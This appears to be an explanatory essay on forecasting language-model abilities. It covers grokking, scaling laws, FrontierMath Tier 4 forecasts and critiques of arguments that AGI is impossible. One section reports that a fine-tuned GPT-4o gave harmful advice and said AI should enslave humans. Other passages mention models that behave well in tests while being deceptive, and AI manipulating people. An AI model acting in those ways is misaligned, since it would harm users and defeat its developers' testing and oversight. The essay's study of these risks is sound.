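Signs of the coming improvement can still appear inside the network. Earlier work on modular addition found circuits that use repeating waves, which naturally represent numbers that return to zero after 96, and traced how these circuits formed before test accuracy improved. Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) uses a task and network simple enough that exact weights solving the problem can be written down. Trained networks reach similar solutions if training lasts long enough and uses a large enough share of the pairs.

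That share can have a threshold. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), small transformers trained on too few examples of modular addition could only memorise them. At a critical amount of data, they slowly reached 100% on the test. With more data, the number of steps they needed to generalise fell from 3,500 to 500. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) adds that larger networks need less data to reach the threshold.

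In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tried to predict the size at which grokking begins. They trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime number, with ten seeds for each combination of size and prime. To measure how long memorisation takes, they also trained the networks on random answers, which have no rule to discover. Small networks found the rule for division before they could have memorised the answers, so they showed no delay between memorising and generalising. Larger networks memorised faster, and grokking should begin at the size where memorising takes less time than generalising.

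Ranking the ten primes by the network size at which the two times crossed gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by the size at which the delays were observed to begin. However, the delays typically began at sizes about 32% smaller than the crossing point, and the gap changed with the training settings. Song and Ye then fitted curves to both times and extended them to larger primes. The curves implied that no network size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. Among the sizes they tried, they found five exceptions, at primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

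This specific prediction was fairly successful, although its constants came from measurements rather than from a theory. It also required knowing every possible question and being able to swap the real answers for random ones. Some simpler models allow a full derivation. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2026) reports exact formulas for how grokking times vary between runs.

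### Percolation

Percolation theory studies thresholds like the one at which a random graph acquires a giant component. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, used it to predict when a transformer would learn which words belong together. They trained the model on an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A sentence could say that a man was tall, but not that a telephone walked.

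The model learned grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, and soon afterwards it improved at other tasks, including unscrambling sentences. It took much longer to learn which descriptions suited which things. Eventually it accepted valid pairs of descriptions and things that had never appeared together in its training data, so it could not have been relying on memory alone.

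Lubana and colleagues treat each pair in the training data as a link between a thing and a property. If men can walk and be stoic, and lawyers can walk, then a chain of links connects lawyers to being stoic. Once there are enough links, a giant component forms, and the model can in principle infer pairs throughout it. If the links are random, this happens at about

√(number of things × number of properties)

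links. With 100 things and 400 properties, the threshold is about 200 of the 40,000 possible pairs. With 1,600 properties, it is about 400, so four times as many properties should only double the training needed.

The experiments matched this prediction. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the point at which the model began to generalise to new descriptions moved in proportion to the square root of that number. They tested how this point moves, which is easier to predict than the training step at which it occurs. The theory failed for a closely related ability, unscrambling descriptive sentences. The point at which the model learned to do this moved with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties would take eight times as much training. With twice as many things in the language, the power rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues had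 no explanation for either power.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes another case, in which theorists can calculate when a simplified network learns to use examples in its prompt. The network memorises its training tasks if there are too few different ones, but can handle new tasks if there is enough variety. The calculation is for linear regression, in the limit where the number of examples and the size of the problem grow together.

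### The missing list of skills

All these derivations start with a task that the researchers specified completely. They know which three digits determine the parity and which pairs of words are valid. Nobody has a comparable specification for natural text, so the same methods are hard to apply to an ability such as writing a proof.

Michaud and colleagues tried to find such a list. They took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by how changes to the model's parameters would affect each prediction. Two predictions that depend on the same parameters in the same way may use the same skill. Many of the groups made sense, including one of tokens that continued numerical sequences. Baherwani and colleagues later confirmed that Pythia models abruptly learn to continue a numbered list.

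The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the quanta model predicts −1.08 from the Pythia scaling law. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with their model but only weakly supports it. The method also assumes that each token depends on one skill, which they consider unrealistic. They also followed the loss on individual tokens across models of different sizes. The loss on a few tokens improved abruptly at one size, but on most it improved at several. They note that some of the abrupt improvements could be due to chance, because they had only one run at each size.

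A model may improve gradually at predicting a token because the prediction depends on many skills, each learned suddenly, or because learning itself is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces, and they accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also doubt that skills are independent, since some may require others. If so, how often a skill is useful would not be enough to predict when a model learns it.

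The experiments also used models far smaller than those that prompted the debate. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, is more than 1,300 times larger than the largest model Baherwani and colleagues studied. They consider it an open question whether more sophisticated abilities in larger models also depend on attention patterns that are hard to find.

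## How well people have predicted which ability comes next

By early 2022, developers could forecast a large model's loss fairly precisely, but not what the model would be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that this odd combination explained much of the industry's behaviour. A company could justify the cost of a larger model because its loss would almost certainly be lower than its predecessor's, but nobody could work out beforehand what would happen once people used it.

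As in the quanta model, performance on one task can change abruptly while the average improves smoothly. In one family of Google models, the share of the models' programs that solved a given problem hardly rose as the models grew a hundredfold. It then rose from 6% to 13% between the models with 68 billion and 138 billion parameters.

Ganguli and colleagues also described a problem unrelated to jumps. People can type anything into a language model, so it may have abilities that nobody notices until someone happens to ask for them. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 solely to run a fantasy role-playing game, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

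A year later, OpenAI published a successful forecast of an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. For a group of problems of similar difficulty, the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) roughly followed

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

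where C is the computation spent on training and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left side is 3 for a small model and falls by a third with each tenfold increase in computation. It will then be 2, 1.33 and 0.89 after one, two and three increases. For a single problem, those four values mean pass rates of about 5%, 14%, 26% and 41%.

OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups. The predictions were very accurate for the group OpenAI presented in detail and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method extrapolates from the pass rates of smaller models, so it works only on problems those models solve often enough to measure. It therefore could not forecast when a model would solve the 15 hardest.

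### Extending a curve of scores

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how far ahead this kind of forecast works. They gave mathematics problems to Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Using only the models trained with less computation, they fitted a similar curve with an added constant for errors that no amount of computation removes. They then extended the curve to the model trained with the most computation and compared the forecast with its actual results.

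With one attempt per problem, the forecast was reliable only if the models used to fit it included some trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. The error then levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, that error would give a forecast of about 3.7% or 6.7%. OpenAI had forecast across a wider gap in computation, but only for problems that all its models could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

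Giving a model many attempts can reveal an ability long before it is useful. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average looks incapable on a normal test, but has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. This doesn't necessarily make forecasting easier. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, they still needed models within a factor of about 30 of the target model's computation to forecast its performance.

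### Inferring one ability from others

Few researchers can afford to train a whole family of models, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used public ones in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight common tests and found that one combination of scores, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Three combinations together accounted for about 97%.

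They then used data from weaker models only to fit an S-shaped curve relating these three numbers to the score on a harder task. From this curve they predicted the scores of stronger models. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The predictions were much better than predictions from training computation alone. The team published its curves in May 2024, and the curves also gave accurate predictions for models released over the following months, including one with 405 billion parameters.

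This is good evidence that some apparent jumps are steep but predictable curves. But the method uses the stronger model's scores on ordinary tests, so forecasting a model that does not exist yet requires forecasting those scores first, and developers differ in how much ability they get from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues also needed some models that did slightly better than chance on the harder task.

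A model's general ability also doesn't determine all of its specific abilities. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

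### Fine-tuning as a preview

Forecasting an ability is hardest when every existing model still performs no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial solution using fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in their prompts, so a weak fine-tuned model gives a preview of how a stronger model would perform without fine-tuning.

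1. Take versions of a small model saved at different points in training, which have different losses.
2. Fine-tune each version on several different amounts of task data, D, and test it.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss E at which scores start to rise, by fitting score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the model's loss before fine-tuning. The score stays at B until L falls below E, and then climbs.
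4. Fit a curve to how E moves as D changes, and extend it down to the handful of examples that a prompt contains.

Snell and colleagues applied this to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the results against models with 7 and 13 billion. On four tests, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the later versions of the small model to see how early they could predict the threshold. For the MMLU exam, they could do so from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. The fraction was similar for grade-school mathematics, but for tests of common sense and grammar they needed models trained with about half the computation.

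An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest version, which had 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because Meta had released no LLaMA 2 model of that size.

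The method is still the most direct way to deal with the flat part of Wei and colleagues' graphs. But it only works for a known task with training examples, and Snell and colleagues do not know why it works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the network, or it may only bring out an ability that is already there.

### Tests that do not follow a curve

These successes may give too favourable an impression, because performance on many tests is harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved along a simple curve as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

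Small changes in method also affected the results. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers measure each model's loss on one separate collection. On a conversational question-answering test, changing that separate collection reversed which training text appeared better. A test of common-sense questions gave a clean curve in one research group's experiments but not in another's, although the two groups used some of the same training text. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable. For now, a good fit on one task is weak evidence that performance on another will follow a predictable curve.

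Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even with a smooth measure, because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed each step from a model's probabilities to its final score, using five families of models and twelve tests. On a set of hard science questions, the log probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with training computation for about 90% of questions. When they compared that probability with those of the other options, the correlation was still that strong for only 40% of questions. Converting the result into right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

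Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 1%, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The correct answer has become twice as likely, but the model now gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change. Schaeffer and colleagues think this may be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to change together.

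### Attainable limits and small experiments

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of public models to estimate what a well-made model, rather than an average one, could achieve on a fixed budget. For each amount of training computation, they estimated a level of performance that 98% of models should stay below. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it on models from the next.

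On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of 98%. On competition mathematics, the limit kept rising. Newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, an improvement that a forecast based on computation alone would have missed.

The stable results are also less impressive than they seem. Across all six tests, the share of newer models below the limit differed from the expected share by 2.2 percentage points on average, but the error was only 3.6 points for a flat limit that ignored computation. Zhang and colleagues compared newer models with older ones only within the same range of computation. Their work is therefore evidence that a limit can still hold for the next generation of models, but it does not test whether the limit extends to larger ones.

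Forecasts may also fail because researchers train their small models badly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimated scaling laws from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Each training run requires settings, such as how far each step moves the parameters. When the team tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations they saw one, but it was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

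Good settings are rarer for small models. About 8% of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few combinations may therefore underestimate how well small models can perform and draw the wrong curve. But the smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, so a thorough search is practical.

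This result concerns loss, and to draw conclusions about abilities, Lourie and colleagues rely on the kind of link between loss and ability that Du and colleagues found. They accept that abilities may be hard to predict. They also warn that small errors add up when one extends a fitted curve, and they recommend using small experiments mainly to choose between designs.

### A known test: FrontierMath Tier 4

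All these methods start from an existing test. Even then, people can be badly wrong about how soon models will pass it.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the best model scored 6.3% and most of the other leading models scored zero. Epoch AI tested models on 48 of the 50 problems then in the set, so 6.3% is three problems. A later model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

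In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. The set had 43 problems by then, two of them public, so the score corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41, or 97.6%.

On the forecasting site Manifold, people bet play money on what the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score would be by the end of 2026. The table gives the probabilities in two saved copies of the question, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*.

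| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability in February 2026 | Probability in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 16% | 12% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

The forecasters correctly expected a large improvement. But in both months they thought a score in the sixties was most likely, and they gave only a 4% chance to the range that GPT-6 Astra reached almost four months before the deadline.

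The test had also changed. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). If the faults had caused right answers to all 19 to be marked wrong, a model that solved everything would have scored only 62% on the original 50. Some forecasters may therefore have unknowingly predicted a score close to the highest possible on the old test. The corrections cannot account for the whole rise, because the best model of July 2025 would have solved at most 22 of the 50 even with credit for all 19 faulty problems.

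One surprise does not prove that a 4% forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes another case, a survey in which the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a test of hard programming problems. The institute concluded from results that came out after the survey closed that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

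Forecasters can underestimate progress on some tests and overestimate it on others, so expecting everything to come sooner would not fix their errors. In a 2025 survey with 413 participants, progress on a hacking test exceeded the combined forecast. But one participant who finished tenth overall overestimated progress on a software engineering test, and two others who did well overall overestimated it on a test of AI research, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

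Groups also disagree widely about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports spring 2026 forecasts of when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 2037 among the public.

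### An unknown behaviour: emergent misalignment

Forecasters can only predict scores for behaviours they have thought of. Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure programs and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

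Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because nobody had trained the model to be hostile in general. When the users in the training examples explained that they needed the code for a computer security class, the model did not become hostile on other subjects, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The team also reproduced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, so researchers could have found it years earlier if they had thought to combine that training with those questions. A better scaling law would not have helped, because the difficulty was not in predicting how larger models would behave.

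The case supports the general expectation that models will surprise their makers, but that expectation would not have led anyone to examine insecure code. Even the safety researchers most worried about hostile AI had no specific reason to look for it in a programming exercise. Once the behaviour had been discovered, anyone could measure it and try to forecast it.

### How to test a new model

If surprises are likely but it is hard to predict what they will be, developers should test each new model rather than assume that it has the same limits as the last one. They should also test during training. Snell and colleagues could predict abilities in models trained with at most about four times as much computation, so a developer who uses ten times as much as for the last model should not rely on a forecast from the old model alone. Testing each time the computation doubles would leave smaller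 gaps to forecast across.

Developers can look for early signs of a dangerous ability by fine-tuning a model on the task and giving it many attempts. Failure under these conditions is better evidence of safety than failure without them, although the model might still succeed with a different prompt or more training data. Customers may also fine-tune the model after release, and emergent misalignment shows that this can change its behaviour far beyond the task they had in mind. Developers should therefore test fine-tuned models on unrelated subjects.

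Finding rare behaviour requires large tests. If a model does something harmful in one answer out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it, provided the test includes the kind of question that brings the behaviour out. A test may not include such questions if nobody has thought of the behaviour, so testers also need to try unfamiliar tasks and let outsiders with different ideas experiment.

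Looking inside the network could help where tests of its answers fall short. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model that behaves well in tests may still be deceptive. But they doubt whether current methods of studying a network's internals are good enough to catch such failures.

No set of tests can cover everything people will type into a model. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring a model after release and be able to restrict or withdraw it when users find something the tests missed. They should still publish specific forecasts before training, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. Comparing those forecasts with the results would show which abilities developers can predict, and how far ahead.

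## The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled, and what it implies for AI

People who stress complexity usually expect AI to do more than its makers planned. A few draw the opposite conclusion, that complexity puts human-level AI out of reach for ever. The fullest version of this argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible. By AGI they mean an AI that is at least as intelligent as human beings, or that copes with the problems around us about as adequately as we do. Slightly condensed, their argument is:

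1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. An AGI is therefore impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one premise. Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" literally. They compare an AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they say that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

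Landgrebe and Smith also use "complex" in a stricter sense than usual. Simon (2023) lists the seven properties they mean by it in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. Among other things, a complex system is chaotic, has a supply of energy that keeps it from settling down, and keeps changing its parts and its boundary with its surroundings. They contrast such systems with "logic systems", such as computers, whose behaviour can be captured by equations.

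The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, and Landgrebe and Smith now apply it to language models such as ChatGPT. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they describe a language model as a partial model of a complex system, which captures some regularities of language, such as mostly correct syntax. But speakers keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions, so no collection of past text is an adequate sample of what people will say next.

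### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

The premise that an AGI must emulate the brain is the easiest to doubt. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means getting the same results, from emulating it, which means getting them in the same way. A pocket calculator gives the same answers as a clerk doing long multiplication, but its designers did not have to study the clerk's brain. According to Rapaport, many AI researchers, perhaps most, want only to get the same results.

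Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers can beat people at Go, which they attribute to the game's fixed rules. But they also count machine translation among AI's great successes, and translation has no fixed rules and deals with sentences that human brains produced. If engineers could build a good translation system without modelling a human translator's brain, we need a reason to think the same approach must fail for other abilities.

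Simon notes that nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. In the same way, an AGI would only have to be another system with human-level intelligence, not a copy of any particular person.

The premise about prediction also has a problem, because engineers often build things whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that resist complete mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers. Language models are a clearer case, since their developers find out what a model can do by training and then testing it.

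Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger when applied to copying a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them. Yet Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) pointed out that nobody could model the worm's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith add that an exact physical simulation of a human brain would require the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. The difficulty of copying a brain is a serious obstacle to living on as a computer program, but much less of one to building a machine that can do a person's work.

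Simon also considers a weaker claim, that a machine must have the seven properties of a complex system even if it doesn't copy a person. He doubts that this would rule out computers. The training of a neural network can be chaotic or nearly so, and it can get stuck in one region of possible solutions and never visit the others. The Game of Life arguably has all seven properties if we judge it by what happens on the grid.

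### What kind of impossibility?

The book's central premise is that nobody can model a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith say this is mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Such a program would have to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Rapaport objects that, unlike Turing, Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof. They argue that each existing method fails, then cite physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought no better method would come. This is evidence that the problem is very hard, whereas a perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics.

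Landgrebe and Smith come close to conceding the point in their 2026 paper. A common objection to their book is that the brain is a physical system and a computer could in principle simulate any physical system. They reply that they never claimed a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable given its equations and starting state, only that nobody can obtain these, which they call "in-practice unobtainability". This is much weaker than the impossibility of solving the halting problem, and it depends on what scientists manage to measure and discover.

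Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. If so, their premise that complex systems cannot be modelled is true by definition, like the popular law that complex systems show emergence. The dispute would then be over whether intelligence belongs to such a system.

### Is a partial model good enough?

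In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), an earlier reply to a critic, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machines can emulate the mind only partially, as a forecast does the weather. But weather forecasts are useful, since they tell a farmer when to harvest without tracking every gust of wind. Similarly, the coarse-grained automata of Israeli and Goldenfeld predict some features of a pattern and ignore the rest.

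Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith demand perfect performance from partial models, for example when they ask for self-driving cars with the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers do not meet that standard. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI is more reasonable, since it requires only that a machine cope about as well as people do.

Simon argues that this definition undermines their case. People live among complex systems such as storms and stock markets. If "coping" with a hurricane means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of it, then people can't cope either. If it means getting by with rough approximations, then computers can help, and our best tools for coping with hurricanes are computer models.

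In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith restated their argument in terms of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They give an example from the physicist Ole Peters of a gamble in which each coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her money left after every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, then after 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,150, while the typical player has 52 pence.

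Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A training program measures a model's average error on past examples. This error reliably predicts future error only if future examples come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of example is as common as before. They argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic, so the distribution changes, and low error in training does not guarantee low error on future examples.

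However, a process can be non-ergodic even if its distribution never changes. Suppose someone picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and then tosses the chosen coin forever. The share of heads will approach 90% or 10%, but the average over many repetitions of the whole experiment is 50%, so the process is not ergodic. A program that has seen many such experiments could still work out within about ten tosses which coin was picked, and then predict 90% of the remaining tosses correctly. Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

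Peters's gamble is also easy to model. Anyone can calculate in advance that a player has about a 14% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. They are right that distributions often change in real life, as when people coin new words or a company rewrites its software, and that a trained model is then not guaranteed to keep working. But this does not prove that the model will fail, and people who face the same changes have no guarantee either.

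### Conversation, software and unfamiliar problems

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that the methods behind machine translation could not be extended to human dialogue. In their 2022 book, they predicted that conversation programs would fail, for example by answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or by failing to understand a pun. Today's chatbots usually handle both, and many people talk to them at length about whatever is on their minds.

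Landgrebe and Smith can answer that they meant dialogue "in its full generality". That makes the claim hard to test, because a single clumsy reply would seem to confirm it, even though people also make mistakes, such as missing puns. Rapaport quotes them as saying that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so their argument depends heavily on how strictly one defines mastery. By 2023, the reviewer for Astral Codex Ten thought that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning, but was unsure whether they would master the use of language in context.

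Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, is persuaded by one of their examples of context, which is how long to pause in a conversation. The right length may depend on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on their moods and social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone. Probably no one could write an equation for this. But people don't use an equation either, and they often misjudge the pause. To judge pauses about as well as we do, a machine would only need to learn from enough conversations.

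Landgrebe and Smith predicted more specifically in October 2026 that tests with constantly renewed material would show that machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this was already false. Some of Zhao and colleagues' small transformers could add longer numbers than any they had trained on, and networks that grok modular addition can solve sums they have never seen. In much harder mathematics, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the unpublished FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, whose answers it could not simply have picked up from the web.

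Landgrebe and Smith might reply that mathematics is a logic system, and that their argument is about open-ended situations. Software engineering is closer to such a situation, because programs have to work with other programs and with people. They point out that language models could reproduce some of the published solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real programming problems, which suggests the solutions were in the training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test after examining 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

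This is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that they were all too high. Some of the faulty tests rejected programs that worked, which would have made the models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests cannot prove their thesis. In a footnote, they also write that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

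Their comparison with crows is harder to assess, since a language model can write software, which no crow can do, but has no body with which to find food. The second edition adds material on practical intelligence, the unconscious skill behind much of what people do. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines can't acquire it because no suitable training data could ever exist. That limit is plausible for a system that learns only from text, but less so for a robot, which can record the results of its own attempts. DeepMind's Go program learned new strategies in a similar way, by playing against itself.

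### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023) make a more modest argument from complexity in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They argue that chaos limits how well any intelligence can predict certain things, however much computing power it has, but not that AGI is impossible. Weather simulations, for example, are useful for about ten days, after which the historical average for the date is a better guide.

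Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through the example of a ball bouncing between three round disks arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Suppose we are wrong about the ball's path by a small distance d.

- The ball hits the disk at a slightly different point from the one we expected, where the surface faces a different way. The difference in angle is at least d/R.
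- A bounce doubles this difference, so the ball leaves at an angle that is off by at least 2d/R.
- By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is at least 2Ld/R away from where we expected it.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball we expected to hit the centre of the next disk might miss it completely.

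Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics rules out a more precise launch is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball, because the uncertainty principle alone would allow roughly ten more bounces. But the ball and the disks are made of moving atoms, so the width of an atom is a sensible practical limit on the launch's precision, and even 22 bounces would not be many.

The calculation is convincing, but Heninger also concludes from it that someone who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. His own description of expert players suggests otherwise. They catch the ball with the flippers, the two bats at the bottom of the table, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, avoiding the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. Each catch also removes the error that has built up, so players can keep scoring without ever predicting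 more than one shot ahead.

Frequent corrections can also control a system that, left alone, nobody could predict for long. When a metre-long stick stands on end with nothing steadying it, any small tilt doubles about every fifth of a second, and the stick soon falls over. A person who keeps moving a hand under it can hold it up for minutes without knowing which way it will lean ten seconds later. A machine that reacts faster can do the same with smaller movements. An upright pendulum will even stay up without anyone monitoring its tilt if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

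Steering requires some way to influence the system, and sometimes there is none. Reacting quickly can't change next month's weather, for example. People can still prepare for whatever happens, such as by building houses that withstand storms.

The limits apply to people as well, so we can't infer from them how far a machine could surpass us. Nobody can predict the pinball's path for 100 bounces, but a player who never tired or lost concentration could still beat every human. To show that AI can't do much better than people at a task, one would have to show that people are already close to the limit. Heninger and Johnson accept that performance well above human level is possible in many tasks.

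They also suggest that chaos in the brain might make it harder for a very intelligent machine to manipulate people. Chaos might well prevent precise control of one person over a long period, but much manipulation relies on averages, which chaos often leaves predictable. For example, a fraudster who sends a million emails doesn't need to know which recipients will reply.

Heninger and Johnson recognise that we can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system. They warn that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and that if neurons behave like this, a simplified model of a neuron may not be good enough to emulate a brain. This supports Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about copying brains. How much this matters depends on how chaotic a brain is, and Simon notes that scientists still disagree about that.

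### Errors over a long task

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for many years chief AI scientist at Meta, has made a similar argument about language models. Each token that a model writes has some chance, e, of being a mistake that ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent and the model never repairs them, the chance that an answer of n tokens is acceptable is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 tokens and about 0.004% over 1,000. The same calculation applies to any task with many steps. Landgrebe and Smith make a comparable claim about approximate models of complex systems. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they say the results of such models "will deviate exponentially from reality".

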